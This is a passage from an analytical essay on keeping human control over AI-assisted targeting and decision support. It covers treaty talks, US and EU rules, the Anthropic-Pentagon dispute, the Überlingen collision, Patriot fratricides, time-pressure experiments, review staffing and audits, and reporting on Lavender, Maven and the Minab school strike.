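States had to decide in November 2026 what to do with the experts' report. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, including 70 of the convention's members, which is a majority of them. The ICRC (2026) had welcomed the draft report in August but wanted several critical elements added. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the issue would settle nothing.

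JURIST reported that the review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty because powers including the United States and Russia opposed one. The delegates instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. They postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and had said in September that the weapons could reduce the harm of war. Most of the participating governments replied that existing law was not written with automated targeting in mind. By then the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, a looser measure than support for negotiations. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome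 a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

Two more years could produce clearer rules for autonomous weapons but will do little for decision support unless the experts widen their subject. States that resist binding rules on weapons are also unlikely to welcome rules on the software their staffs use. Amoroso and colleagues suggest other forums, such as the reviews of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the international summits on responsible military AI. If a treaty proves impossible, they would put the requirements into national doctrine and military manuals, which might in time lead to shared international norms.

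### American policy

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop. According to Wood, its design requirements include that trained operators can readily understand the weapon, see its status, and follow clear procedures to switch its functions on and off. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

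The directive covers some systems that give advice. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out possible targets to an operator or prioritize selected targets, as long as the operator decides which ones to engage. The directive therefore covers a target cue built into a weapon's own controls, but not a planning program on a headquarters computer, which may influence far more strikes. Just Security called for the Pentagon to close this gap.

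The White House ordered a 90-day review in June 2026, and the 90 days ended in September. A revision that only adjusted the weapon categories would not change how the rules treat headquarters software. To cover advice, a revision would have to regulate what that software shows the person who approves a strike.

Diplomacy has produced a broader but vaguer promise. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. This would cover an officer's decision to follow a target list. But involvement alone is a very low standard, since the first of the three officers was involved in all 60 of her decisions. No written statement from the talks contained the agreement. China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke described in December,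 was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but it did not define control.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in early 2026 raised the question of whether a supplier may set such a rule itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplied AI to the Pentagon on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose.

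Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, justified the limit on weapons by saying that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable.

Pentagon officials replied that the law and the military's own policies already governed these uses, and that a private company should not have a say over military operations. They also said they had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the weapons than about who should decide about them.

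Each side had a point about control. The government answers to voters and courts for its use of force, and a commander can't plan well if a supplier might object halfway through an operation. But a developer may know best how its model fails, and a promise to obey the law doesn't help an officer who doesn't know about those failures. An independent reliability test whose results both sides accepted would have addressed Amodei's stated reason but not the Pentagon's objection to a supplier's veto.

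When Anthropic refused to drop the limits in February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures, finding they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate supply-chain designation, made under another law, while it considered the case. These early rulings concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, and neither court had to decide how much human control a weapon needs.

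The disputed limit did not cover advice. Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the ways the military already used Claude. Anthropic's terms allowed a model to help draw up a list of 60 targets as long as a person made the final decision, but they did not specify whether that person had ten seconds or an hour to consider each target.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

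The EU has the most detailed law on human oversight of AI advice. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
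- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the two articles cover knowledge, authority to refuse and the ability to change the outcome. Neither sets a minimum time for reviewing a decision, so an emergency dispatcher handling 200 calls an hour could have an excellent override button but too little time to judge when to use it.

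These duties clearly apply to AI that gives advice. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that classifies emergency calls or sorts emergency patients by urgency, so it would cover a real version of the experimental crisis line. Other civilian rules also cover advice, including the data protection law interpreted in the SCHUFA judgment and the FDA's rules on clinical software.

But the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It will require a hospital that buys a triage program to arrange for proper oversight, but not an army that commissions one only for the battlefield. The civilian duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. They would now apply from December 2027 for the uses on the Act's own list and from August 2028 for AI built into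 regulated products such as medical devices.

### Which rules reach the officer with the list

| Rule | Weapons that fire by themselves | Advice to a person who decides | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laws of war | Yes | Yes, through the duties of the person | Binding |
| UN experts' report of September 2026 | Yes | Only if the software is part of such a weapon | Not binding |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Only functions built into a weapon | Binding inside the Pentagon |
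| US-China understanding, as Bessent described it | Probably | Yes | Spoken account only |
| Anthropic's contract terms | Yes | No | Rejected by the Pentagon |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | Yes, in high-risk civilian uses | Law, with its duties postponed |

The laws of war bind the officer because they apply to people, not software. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. This duty is the same whether the proposal to attack came from a colleague, a chatbot or a ranked list. Amoroso and colleagues think existing law can be read as requiring meaningful human control over AI advice.

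How much the officer must check depends on what is "feasible". If the new photographs are one click away and the strike is planned for tomorrow, she would have little excuse for not checking the building. If her headquarters gives her ten seconds per site, she may argue that checking was not feasible for her. The failure then lies with the commander who set that pace, because he also plans the attack and could have allowed more time. The law supports blaming him, but it doesn't specify how many minutes he must allow for each building.

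## Keeping control when time is short

The time a commander should give an officer to consider each building depends on what can go wrong in the meantime. A missile crew or a pilot on a collision course has seconds. A team following a moving vehicle or treating a patient whose heart has stopped has minutes. An officer planning strikes on buildings usually has hours or days.

*Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) argues that control depends on when people decide and how long they have, as well as on who decides. In ten seconds, a person can recognise a pattern and press a button. Five minutes is enough to compare two photographs and phone a colleague, and a few hours is enough to send a drone. The paper's guidelines, which come from earlier research and expert workshops rather than a trial, include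 preparing routines before an emergency. Medicine already does this for cardiac arrest. Resuscitation teams rehearse a fixed sequence of steps, and a portable defibrillator analyses the heart's rhythm and tells a bystander whether to give a shock.

### Why aviation chose commands

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, for encounters that leave pilots only seconds to act. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and divides the distance to each by its closing speed to estimate the time left before they meet. Two aircraft eight nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots have 30 seconds. According to *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter from the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, the first alert comes 15 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. This alert helps the pilots look for the other aircraft and prepares them for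 a possible order, but the FAA tells them not to manoeuvre in response to it. The order to climb or descend comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach.

Pilots need an order rather than better information, because two crews who both see the danger clearly may both decide to descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange data and choose opposite directions. The pilots also have little to disagree about, since everyone on board wants to avoid a collision and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm. Designers could also test the system thoroughly, by running millions of simulated encounters. The FAA reports that near-collisions with TCAS are less than 10% of what they would be without it. The same safety studies found that TCAS would also cause a few near-collisions, so its orders are not always right.

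On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with a crew of two were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau, gives the times of the main events before the collision:

- 50 seconds before: TCAS alerted both crews to traffic.
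- 43 seconds before: the air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend.
- 36 seconds before: TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.
- 29 seconds before: the controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev.
- 8 seconds before: TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb faster.

The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided, and all 71 people aboard died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out the TCAS order to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

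The controller had less information than TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system he was unwittingly overruling. He was covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested, and he did not know that his visual collision warning was unavailable. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent 13 seconds before the collision, but he missed the message because of overlapping radio calls.

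The Tupolev's crew had reason to trust the controller. Flight International reported that the aircraft's manual, Russian regulations and the TCAS manufacturer's guidance all gave a controller's instructions priority over a TCAS order. But training material that ICAO had circulated in 1997 gave TCAS priority. The pilots had half a minute to choose between conflicting rules that regulators had left in place for years.

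A near-collision over Japan in 2001 had followed the same pattern. In August 2002 ICAO urged its member states to make sure pilots followed TCAS over a conflicting instruction, and in October the BFU asked ICAO to make this an international requirement. ICAO strengthened its procedures in 2003, as its *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) records. *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, published by the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, requires pilots to follow a TCAS order even against a controller's instruction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

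This is a strong case for letting a machine's recommendation outrank a person's. It also shows how people can keep control when there are only seconds to act. They set the ranking in advance, when they had time to study accidents and consult governments, and left the pilot a narrow power to refuse.

But a clear rule has not made pilots obey reliably. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* used radar data covering nine million flight hours over Europe. It classed only 38% of TCAS orders as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots did not follow the order or flew the opposite way. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the order, but pilots still flew almost a third of orders incorrectly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), puts movements in the opposite direction at 34%.

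When two aircraft both carry TCAS, a crew that ignores its order limits the other unit's options, and ICAO warns that this can leave the other aircraft worse protected than if the first had no TCAS at all. Designers have since changed the software so it can reverse its orders in more cases where one aircraft follows the other up or down. They also replaced the order "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off" because pilots sometimes responded to the old wording by moving the wrong way. Airbus has added an autopilot function that helps crews fly the manoeuvre.

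### The Patriot batteries of 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had wrongly classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery's crew accepted the classification. At Überlingen, by contrast, a crew had rejected a correct order. Ten days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

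The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The system's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the crew had trained mainly on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The battery also lacked its own communications equipment, so the crew did not have a full picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

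The inquiry's point about waiting doesn't mean that Patriot crews should always hold fire, because a crew that waits for a real missile may die. But the comparison with TCAS shows that lack of time alone doesn't justify a command. A mistaken TCAS order usually moves an aircraft a few hundred feet up or down, while a mistaken Patriot engagement can kill everyone on board. TCAS also relies on altitudes reported by other aircraft, but a Patriot crew has to infer hostile intent from an object that may not reply.

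Friendly aircraft also greatly outnumbered enemy missiles. A Pentagon advisory panel later counted about 41,000 coalition sorties during the campaign and nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. Even if software misclassified only one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew that had seen only simulated attacks, in which almost every alarm is real, would not be used to so many false alarms.

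### Advice against the clock

Time pressure can make people follow a machine too readily, depending on when they see its advice. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), people searched X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, some alone and some with an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the X-ray, and the shorter time worsened decisions with or without the aid. In the second, the advice came after they had inspected the X-ray, and the shorter time harmed only the decisions of people working alone. In both experiments, people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

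*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 316 online participants had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each case was a logic puzzle. A correct but second-best medicine earned half a point, and the AI's recommendations averaged 0.70 points. Some participants saw the recommendation before answering, while others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing it. On-screen timers put half of the participants under time pressure.

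| | No timers | With timers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over-reliance, recommendation first | 41% | 59% |
| Over-reliance, own answer first | 36% | 44% |
| Seconds per puzzle, recommendation first | 76 | 41 |
| Seconds per puzzle, own answer first | 79 | 55 |
| Score, recommendation first | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Score, own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Score, no AI | 0.66 | 0.51 |

Over-reliance, which here means giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best, rose significantly among people who saw the recommendation first. Their score hardly fell, though, because they saved time on the puzzles where the AI was right. At these speeds, they would each earn about 22 points in 20 minutes, compared with about 17 for someone who answered first and 14 for someone with no AI. A doctor facing a queue of casualties might therefore reasonably want the recommendation first. An officer with a high L,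 who thinks a wrongful strike is much worse than a missed target, has more reason to prefer the slower design.

But time pressure doesn't always increase reliance on AI. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied the time people had before giving a first answer and the time they had to reconsider it after seeing an AI's suggestion. The effect of the first period depended on the task. People tended to stick to their first answer, but were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to reconsider. A last-second warning that a building is a school may therefore fail to change an officer's mind because she has no time to take it in.

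*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, by Tatasciore and Loft, tested a task closer to military work, in which people assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. According to a summary in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, by Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), the result was more familiar, with people catching fewer of the machine's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

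Salatino and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The participants acted as drone operators and had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI's recommendation. They attacked in 96% of cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% where it was clearly wrong, and 60% where they had to weigh a military advantage against harm to civilians or infrastructure. The researchers report that neither the AI nor the time limit significantly affected how often participants attacked.

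The officers felt slightly less responsible when they had AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 75 without AI and 69 with it, and at 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with 4 seconds. People can feel less responsible without deciding worse. The published results don't separate right recommendations from wrong ones, so they can't show whether the officers relied on the AI too much.

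### Urgency that software creates

Swaroop and colleagues used a 60-second countdown for each puzzle as a suggested limit. The number turned orange, then red, and then negative, but people could keep working. They had 20 minutes with or without the timers. When people saw the AI's recommendation first, the display alone nearly halved the time they spent on each puzzle.

A headquarters could accidentally put its officers under artificial time pressure. An approaching missile or a stopped heart imposes a real deadline, but a list of 60 buildings with a countdown beside each creates an artificial one, as does software that nominates targets faster than people can review them. To tell the difference, a commander can ask what gets worse if the officer takes another ten minutes. The urgency is real if a missile will land or a vehicle will disappear. If the only consequence is a longer queue, the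 headquarters has created the urgency and can remove it.

The two can also mix. Suppose a camera detects a launcher that will stay in place for an hour, but the report waits 55 minutes behind less important ones. The officer really does have only five minutes, but a better queue would have given her most of an hour.

People may keep hurrying after time pressure ends. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues alternated five-minute periods with and without timers. Once people had worked under time pressure, they stayed fast after the timers were removed. An officer who spends the morning on missile alerts might therefore work at the same pace on planned strikes in the afternoon, and keeping the two jobs apart would be a simple precaution.

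A large number of targets can create time pressure even when no single decision has a deadline. A headquarters that reviews 1,000 targets a day and spends 30 minutes on each needs 500 hours of reviewers' time a day. That requires about 21 reviewers on duty at all times, which means 63 people working eight-hour shifts without days off. At 20 seconds per target, one person could review all 1,000 in under six hours.

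| Time per target | Work per day for 1,000 targets | Reviewers on duty around the clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1, for less than a quarter of the day |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 21 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 84 |

These figures assume that targets arrive evenly. If half of them arrive within six hours, the headquarters needs 42 reviewers during that period to give each target 30 minutes. Without the extra people, the time per target falls to 15 minutes, even if nobody has decided that 15 minutes is enough.

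Sixty-three trained reviewers is a lot, but an army that can attack 1,000 targets in a day could supply them. When a commander says there is no time to review planned strikes, that is therefore often the result of a choice about staffing or the number of strikes.

### Ways to keep control

One way for commanders to protect the time and knowledge that control requires is to set limits on place, time and target type in advance, so that most of the thinking happens at a calmer moment. A missile battery might have permission to fire automatically only at objects falling towards a city, outside the corridors that friendly aircraft use, and only until midnight. These limits protect aircraft in the corridors even if the crew has no time to identify them, but a real missile could get through along a corridor. The limits can also be too broad, like the Patriot's criteria, or go out of date when friendly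 aircraft change their routes. When the limits expire, someone has to decide whether to renew them, though a tired officer may do so without checking.

For planned strikes, a commander can cap the rate of approvals. If each reviewer may approve at most two targets an hour, ten reviewers on duty around the clock can approve at most 480 a day. This protects the time for each review, but if the software nominates 1,000 targets that day, the other 520 have to wait, and some of them may be missile launchers. The cap should apply per person and per hour, because a daily cap for the whole headquarters would still allow a rush before midnight. It should count only approvals, so that refusing a target doesn't use up an officer's allowance. Staff could still evade the cap by listing a whole street as one target, or start to treat the maximum as a quota. A commander is also most likely to suspend it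 on the busiest night, when reviewers need it most.

Sorting cases by stakes makes better use of reviewers' time. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 targets are isolated military sites that need five minutes each and 200 are near civilians and need an hour each. The total review time falls from 500 hours to about 267, so 12 reviewers on duty are enough instead of 21, and the targets near civilians get twice as much review time as before. Neerincx and colleagues describe a related approach, in which people attend immediately to time-critical tasks while software handles routine ones, and they cite a 2010 study in a real command setting that found large gains in efficiency. But urgency is a poor guide to stakes, because a planned strike beside a school can wait until tomorrow and still should never be treated as routine.

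The sorting fails if it relies on the same mistake as the nomination. A school that an old file lists as a barracks could end up among the isolated military sites and get five minutes of review. The headquarters can reduce this risk by sorting on facts that don't depend on the software's output, such as the age of the file and the distance to the nearest homes. It can also give a random sample of the supposedly easy cases a full review.

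If "hold" is the default, an officer's silence can't cause a strike, and waiting does little harm when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. The choice of default is harder in missile defence. Suppose an object is either a missile that would kill ten people if nobody stopped it or an airliner carrying 200, and interceptors never miss. Counting only lives, firing is the better default if the object is more than about 95% likely to be a missile. If the alternative is a friendly jet with a crew of two, the threshold falls to about 17%. The right default therefore depends on what else could be in the sky, and a battery that moves from a closed war zone to a busy air route may need a different one. A hold default can also fail in an ordinary headquarters if officers learn to clear the queue by pressing "approve" on everything.

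Adding a second reviewer guards against one person's fatigue or inattention. After Überlingen, the BFU recommended that Zurich always keep at least two controllers on active duty. Zurich's managers had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other slept. But a second reviewer doubles the hours, so 30-minute reviews of 1,000 targets would need 42 people on duty. The benefit also depends on how independent the reviewers are. If each misses 20% of wrongful targets for unrelated reasons, both will miss only 4%. If half of each reviewer's misses happen because the shared file lacks a crucial fact, both will miss about 11%. Skitka's student pairs did no better than students working alone, so the second officer should ideally start from the photographs, without seeing the first officer's decision or the machine's recommendation.

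The power to abort a strike lets people act on information that arrives after approval, such as a camera image of children entering the building. It requires a weapon that can turn away or disable itself, a communications link that the enemy can't easily jam, and someone who keeps watching. At Überlingen the controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, then turned back to another aircraft and missed the growing danger. An army would have to reserve staff to keep watch. The power to abort is useless if the missile arrives before anyone can react, and it can do harm if officers approve doubtful targets because they expect someone to stop a mistake later.

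When a decision must be made in seconds, limits set in advance matter most, because neither a rate cap nor a second opinion can help once a missile is approaching. A team with a few minutes can also use a default to hold, the power to abort, and perhaps a second reviewer who is already at the screen. A headquarters planning the next day's strikes can use all six measures.

### Signs that control has gone

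A commander with all of these rules in place can still lose control if people stop following them. Logs are a better check than asking people what they do. In EUROCONTROL and IATA's survey of 3,800 pilots, *TCAS RA Not Followed*, pilots reported not following 15% of TCAS orders, far below the share in the radar data. The two figures cover different flights and use different definitions, but pilots may also remember their responses as better than they were. The radar data also showed Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, that aircraft flew every day with TCAS out of service or set to give only traffic alerts, so their pilots would get no order to climb or descend.

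The simplest record for a headquarters to keep is how long each review took. If the evidence takes four minutes to read and officers approve most targets in 20 seconds, they aren't reading it. Averages can hide this. An average of 30 minutes across 1,000 targets could mean half an hour for each, or 20 seconds for 900 of them and nearly five hours for each of the other 100. The auditor should therefore look at the shortest reviews, and at whether the officer opened the photographs. A long review doesn't prove that the officer read the evidence, because they may have left the file open while doing something else.

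Refusal rates are most useful when the auditor compares busy and quiet periods. Suppose officers refuse 6% of targets on nights when they review 60 and 1% on nights when they review 300. If the software is no more accurate on the busy nights, the officers are probably missing more of its mistakes. If the refusal rate falls towards the end of each shift, that would suggest fatigue. But a commander should not set a quota for refusals, because officers could meet it by rejecting good targets at random.

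Planted test cases measure more directly whether people notice errors. Airport scanners do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If a headquarters plants 20 wrongful targets among 1,000 and expects its reviewers to catch 80% of them, they should find about 16. Reviewers with that catch rate would find ten or fewer only about 0.3% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for such a result. The planted cases need to vary, because officers who learn that every test involves an old file will check the date and overlook other errors. The headquarters also has to be certain that a test case approved by mistake can never reach a weapon, which is a good reason to begin with exercises.

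Commanders should decide before an operation how they will respond to bad results. For example, they could halve the hourly cap whenever reviewers miss too many planted cases, and raise it again only after the reviewers pass a new test. Without such a rule, a commander who is already behind schedule will have to decide whether to slow down.

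## AI-supported targeting in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza and Iran, officers approved strikes from lists that software had helped to produce. Neither the Israeli nor the American military has published logs of how its officers reviewed those lists, so most of what outsiders know about the officers' role comes from anonymous officers and officials who spoke to journalists. Some information is on the record, and satellite images can confirm a little more.

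### The Gospel and Lavender

In November 2023, a few weeks into its war with Hamas, the Israeli military said on its website that one of its systems, the Gospel, rapidly extracts intelligence and recommends targets, mostly buildings, to human analysts. The stated goal was for the system's recommendation to match the analyst's identification completely. This is a strange goal for a review, because analysts could meet it by approving every recommendation.

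Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview that year that AI-supported targeting produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza. People had previously found about 50 a year there. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed current and former members of Israeli intelligence for *A mass assassination factory* (2023), published in +972 Magazine. He reported that the Gospel, an AI system that recommends targets, had made it possible to bomb on a much larger scale, including the homes of suspected junior militants.

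Abraham's second investigation, *Lavender* (2024), concerned a system that marks people. Six Israeli intelligence officers described to him how it worked in the first weeks of the war:

1. Lavender used surveillance data to score people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Frequently changing phones, for example, could raise a score.
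2. The military chose a cut-off, and people above it became potential targets. At one point there were about 37,000 of them.
3. An officer reviewed each name, often for about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.
4. Other software sent an alert when the man entered his family home, where the military often bombed him.

The officers said that the military approved this use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 had no such link to either group. The 20-second check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man who had the same name as a militant or a phone that a militant once used.

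Lavender's score is an answer, because it doesn't compare actions. By applying a cut-off, the military turned the score into something close to a decision, much as German banks did with SCHUFA's credit scores. People also made the value judgments. According to Abraham's sources, the military allowed strikes on junior militants that it expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. One source said that on days with too few targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. A shortage of targets doesn't make a mistake less serious, so it doesn't justify a lower cut-off. Lowering the cut-off also makes the 90% accuracy figure too optimistic, because it adds people whom the system rates as less likely to be militants.

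The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying in April 2024 that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said its information systems are tools for analysts, who must check independently that each target is lawful, and described the system in Abraham's report as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

In both accounts, a person approved each target, but the accounts differ on how much that person did. Only records of the reviews could settle this. The military's rule requires analysts to check independently, but it is possible that few at headquarters had time to.

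Later reporting supported parts of Abraham's account. Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2024 that the Israeli military's digital tools apparently relied on faulty data and rough approximations. The New York Times found that December that an order issued on the first day of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike. In February 2025 an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press about an error by translation software, which gives answers rather than recommending actions. The software had picked the wrong meaning of an Arabic word that can mean either a payment or the grip of a grenade launcher. The person checking the translation at first missed the error, which could have put people who were talking about money on a target list.

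### What Maven did in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American commanders relied on the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) draws on a public talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said that Maven combined radar signals, imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to hit a target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Commanders who had once consulted eight or nine systems could now do all of this by clicking on one screen.

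By the Pentagon's account, Maven therefore both answered questions and recommended actions. Anthropic's language model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, but its role is less certain. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Claude scanned and summarised documents, which would be answering. Klare describes the combined system as able to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance, which would be recommending. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes roughly 1,000 suggested targets on the first day to Claude itself.

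*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. If the software suggested 1,000 targets and the military struck 1,000, people either rejected almost none of the suggestions or added targets from elsewhere. Someone may also have confused targets suggested with targets struck.

By the White House's count, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of the US strikes. "Supported" could mean that Maven found a target or only that it displayed one people had chosen years earlier. The difference matters in the case of Minab, a city in southern Iran where missiles hit a primary school on the first morning of the campaign.

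### A school in an old file

The school's situation was much like that of the imaginary building beside the naval base. Satellite images from 2013 show it inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base and it had its own entrance. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* adds that the watchtowers had disappeared, the yard had painted markings for sports, and the walls had blue and pink decorations. The school had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times.

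None of this reached the target records. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains them, still labelled the building as military. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, writes that a government analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. But the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry.

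The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

CNN reported in July 2026, citing three unnamed sources, that both MIDB and MARS contained warnings that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use. According to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), Xinhua's Chinese summary of that report, Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated the most urgent ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft that could threaten US forces. When the war began, many lower-priority entries were reportedly still out of date, some by ten years. Senior commanders approved strikes on these targets anyway, which two of the sources attributed to "expediency".

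Fewer staff were also checking for civilian sites such as schools. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by 90%. These teams help commanders list places they must not strike and check that targets are military. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the team in the command responsible for Iran had shrunk from ten people to one, and none of its staff reviewed the Minab site. US doctrine also includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

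When the war began, the school announced that it was closing, but many parents had 30 minutes or less to collect their children. A teacher who survived said that the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. Just Security reports an earlier strike, between about 10:00 and 10:45, and three missiles, while most accounts describe two. The second missile hit a prayer room where staff had moved some of the children. If the teacher's timing is right, nobody could have studied the damage from the first missile before the second arrived, so being able to abort would have been of little use.

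Video shows an American-made Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base that day, and weapons experts found that fragments from the school matched that type of missile. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks.

### The death toll

Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian casualties, identified at least 157 of the dead by name. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) gives the Iranian authorities' early figure, and Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* gives the figure from Iranian state media.

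| Deaths | Of whom children | Whose count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 156 | 120 pupils | The prosecutor of Minab County, April 2026, revised from 168 |
| At least 157 | 123 | Airwars, updated October 2026 |
| At least 175 | Mostly children | Iranian authorities, March 2026 |
| 182 | 168 | Iranian state media, as CNN reported in July |

The two lowest counts are the most reliable, because the prosecutor's count followed a detailed investigation and Airwars checked names against independent sources. The prosecutor's total includes a six-month-old fetus. The highest count may come from a misreading, since 168 was an early total for everyone killed, but later reports give it as the number of children. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although many reports describe a girls' school.

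### Did AI play a part?

The first reports mostly suggested that AI was not the cause. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error and unlikely to be new technology. The Washington Post (2026) likewise reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti's sources said AI might not have been needed because the base was a fixed site, probably from a list that people had compiled over decades, and the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

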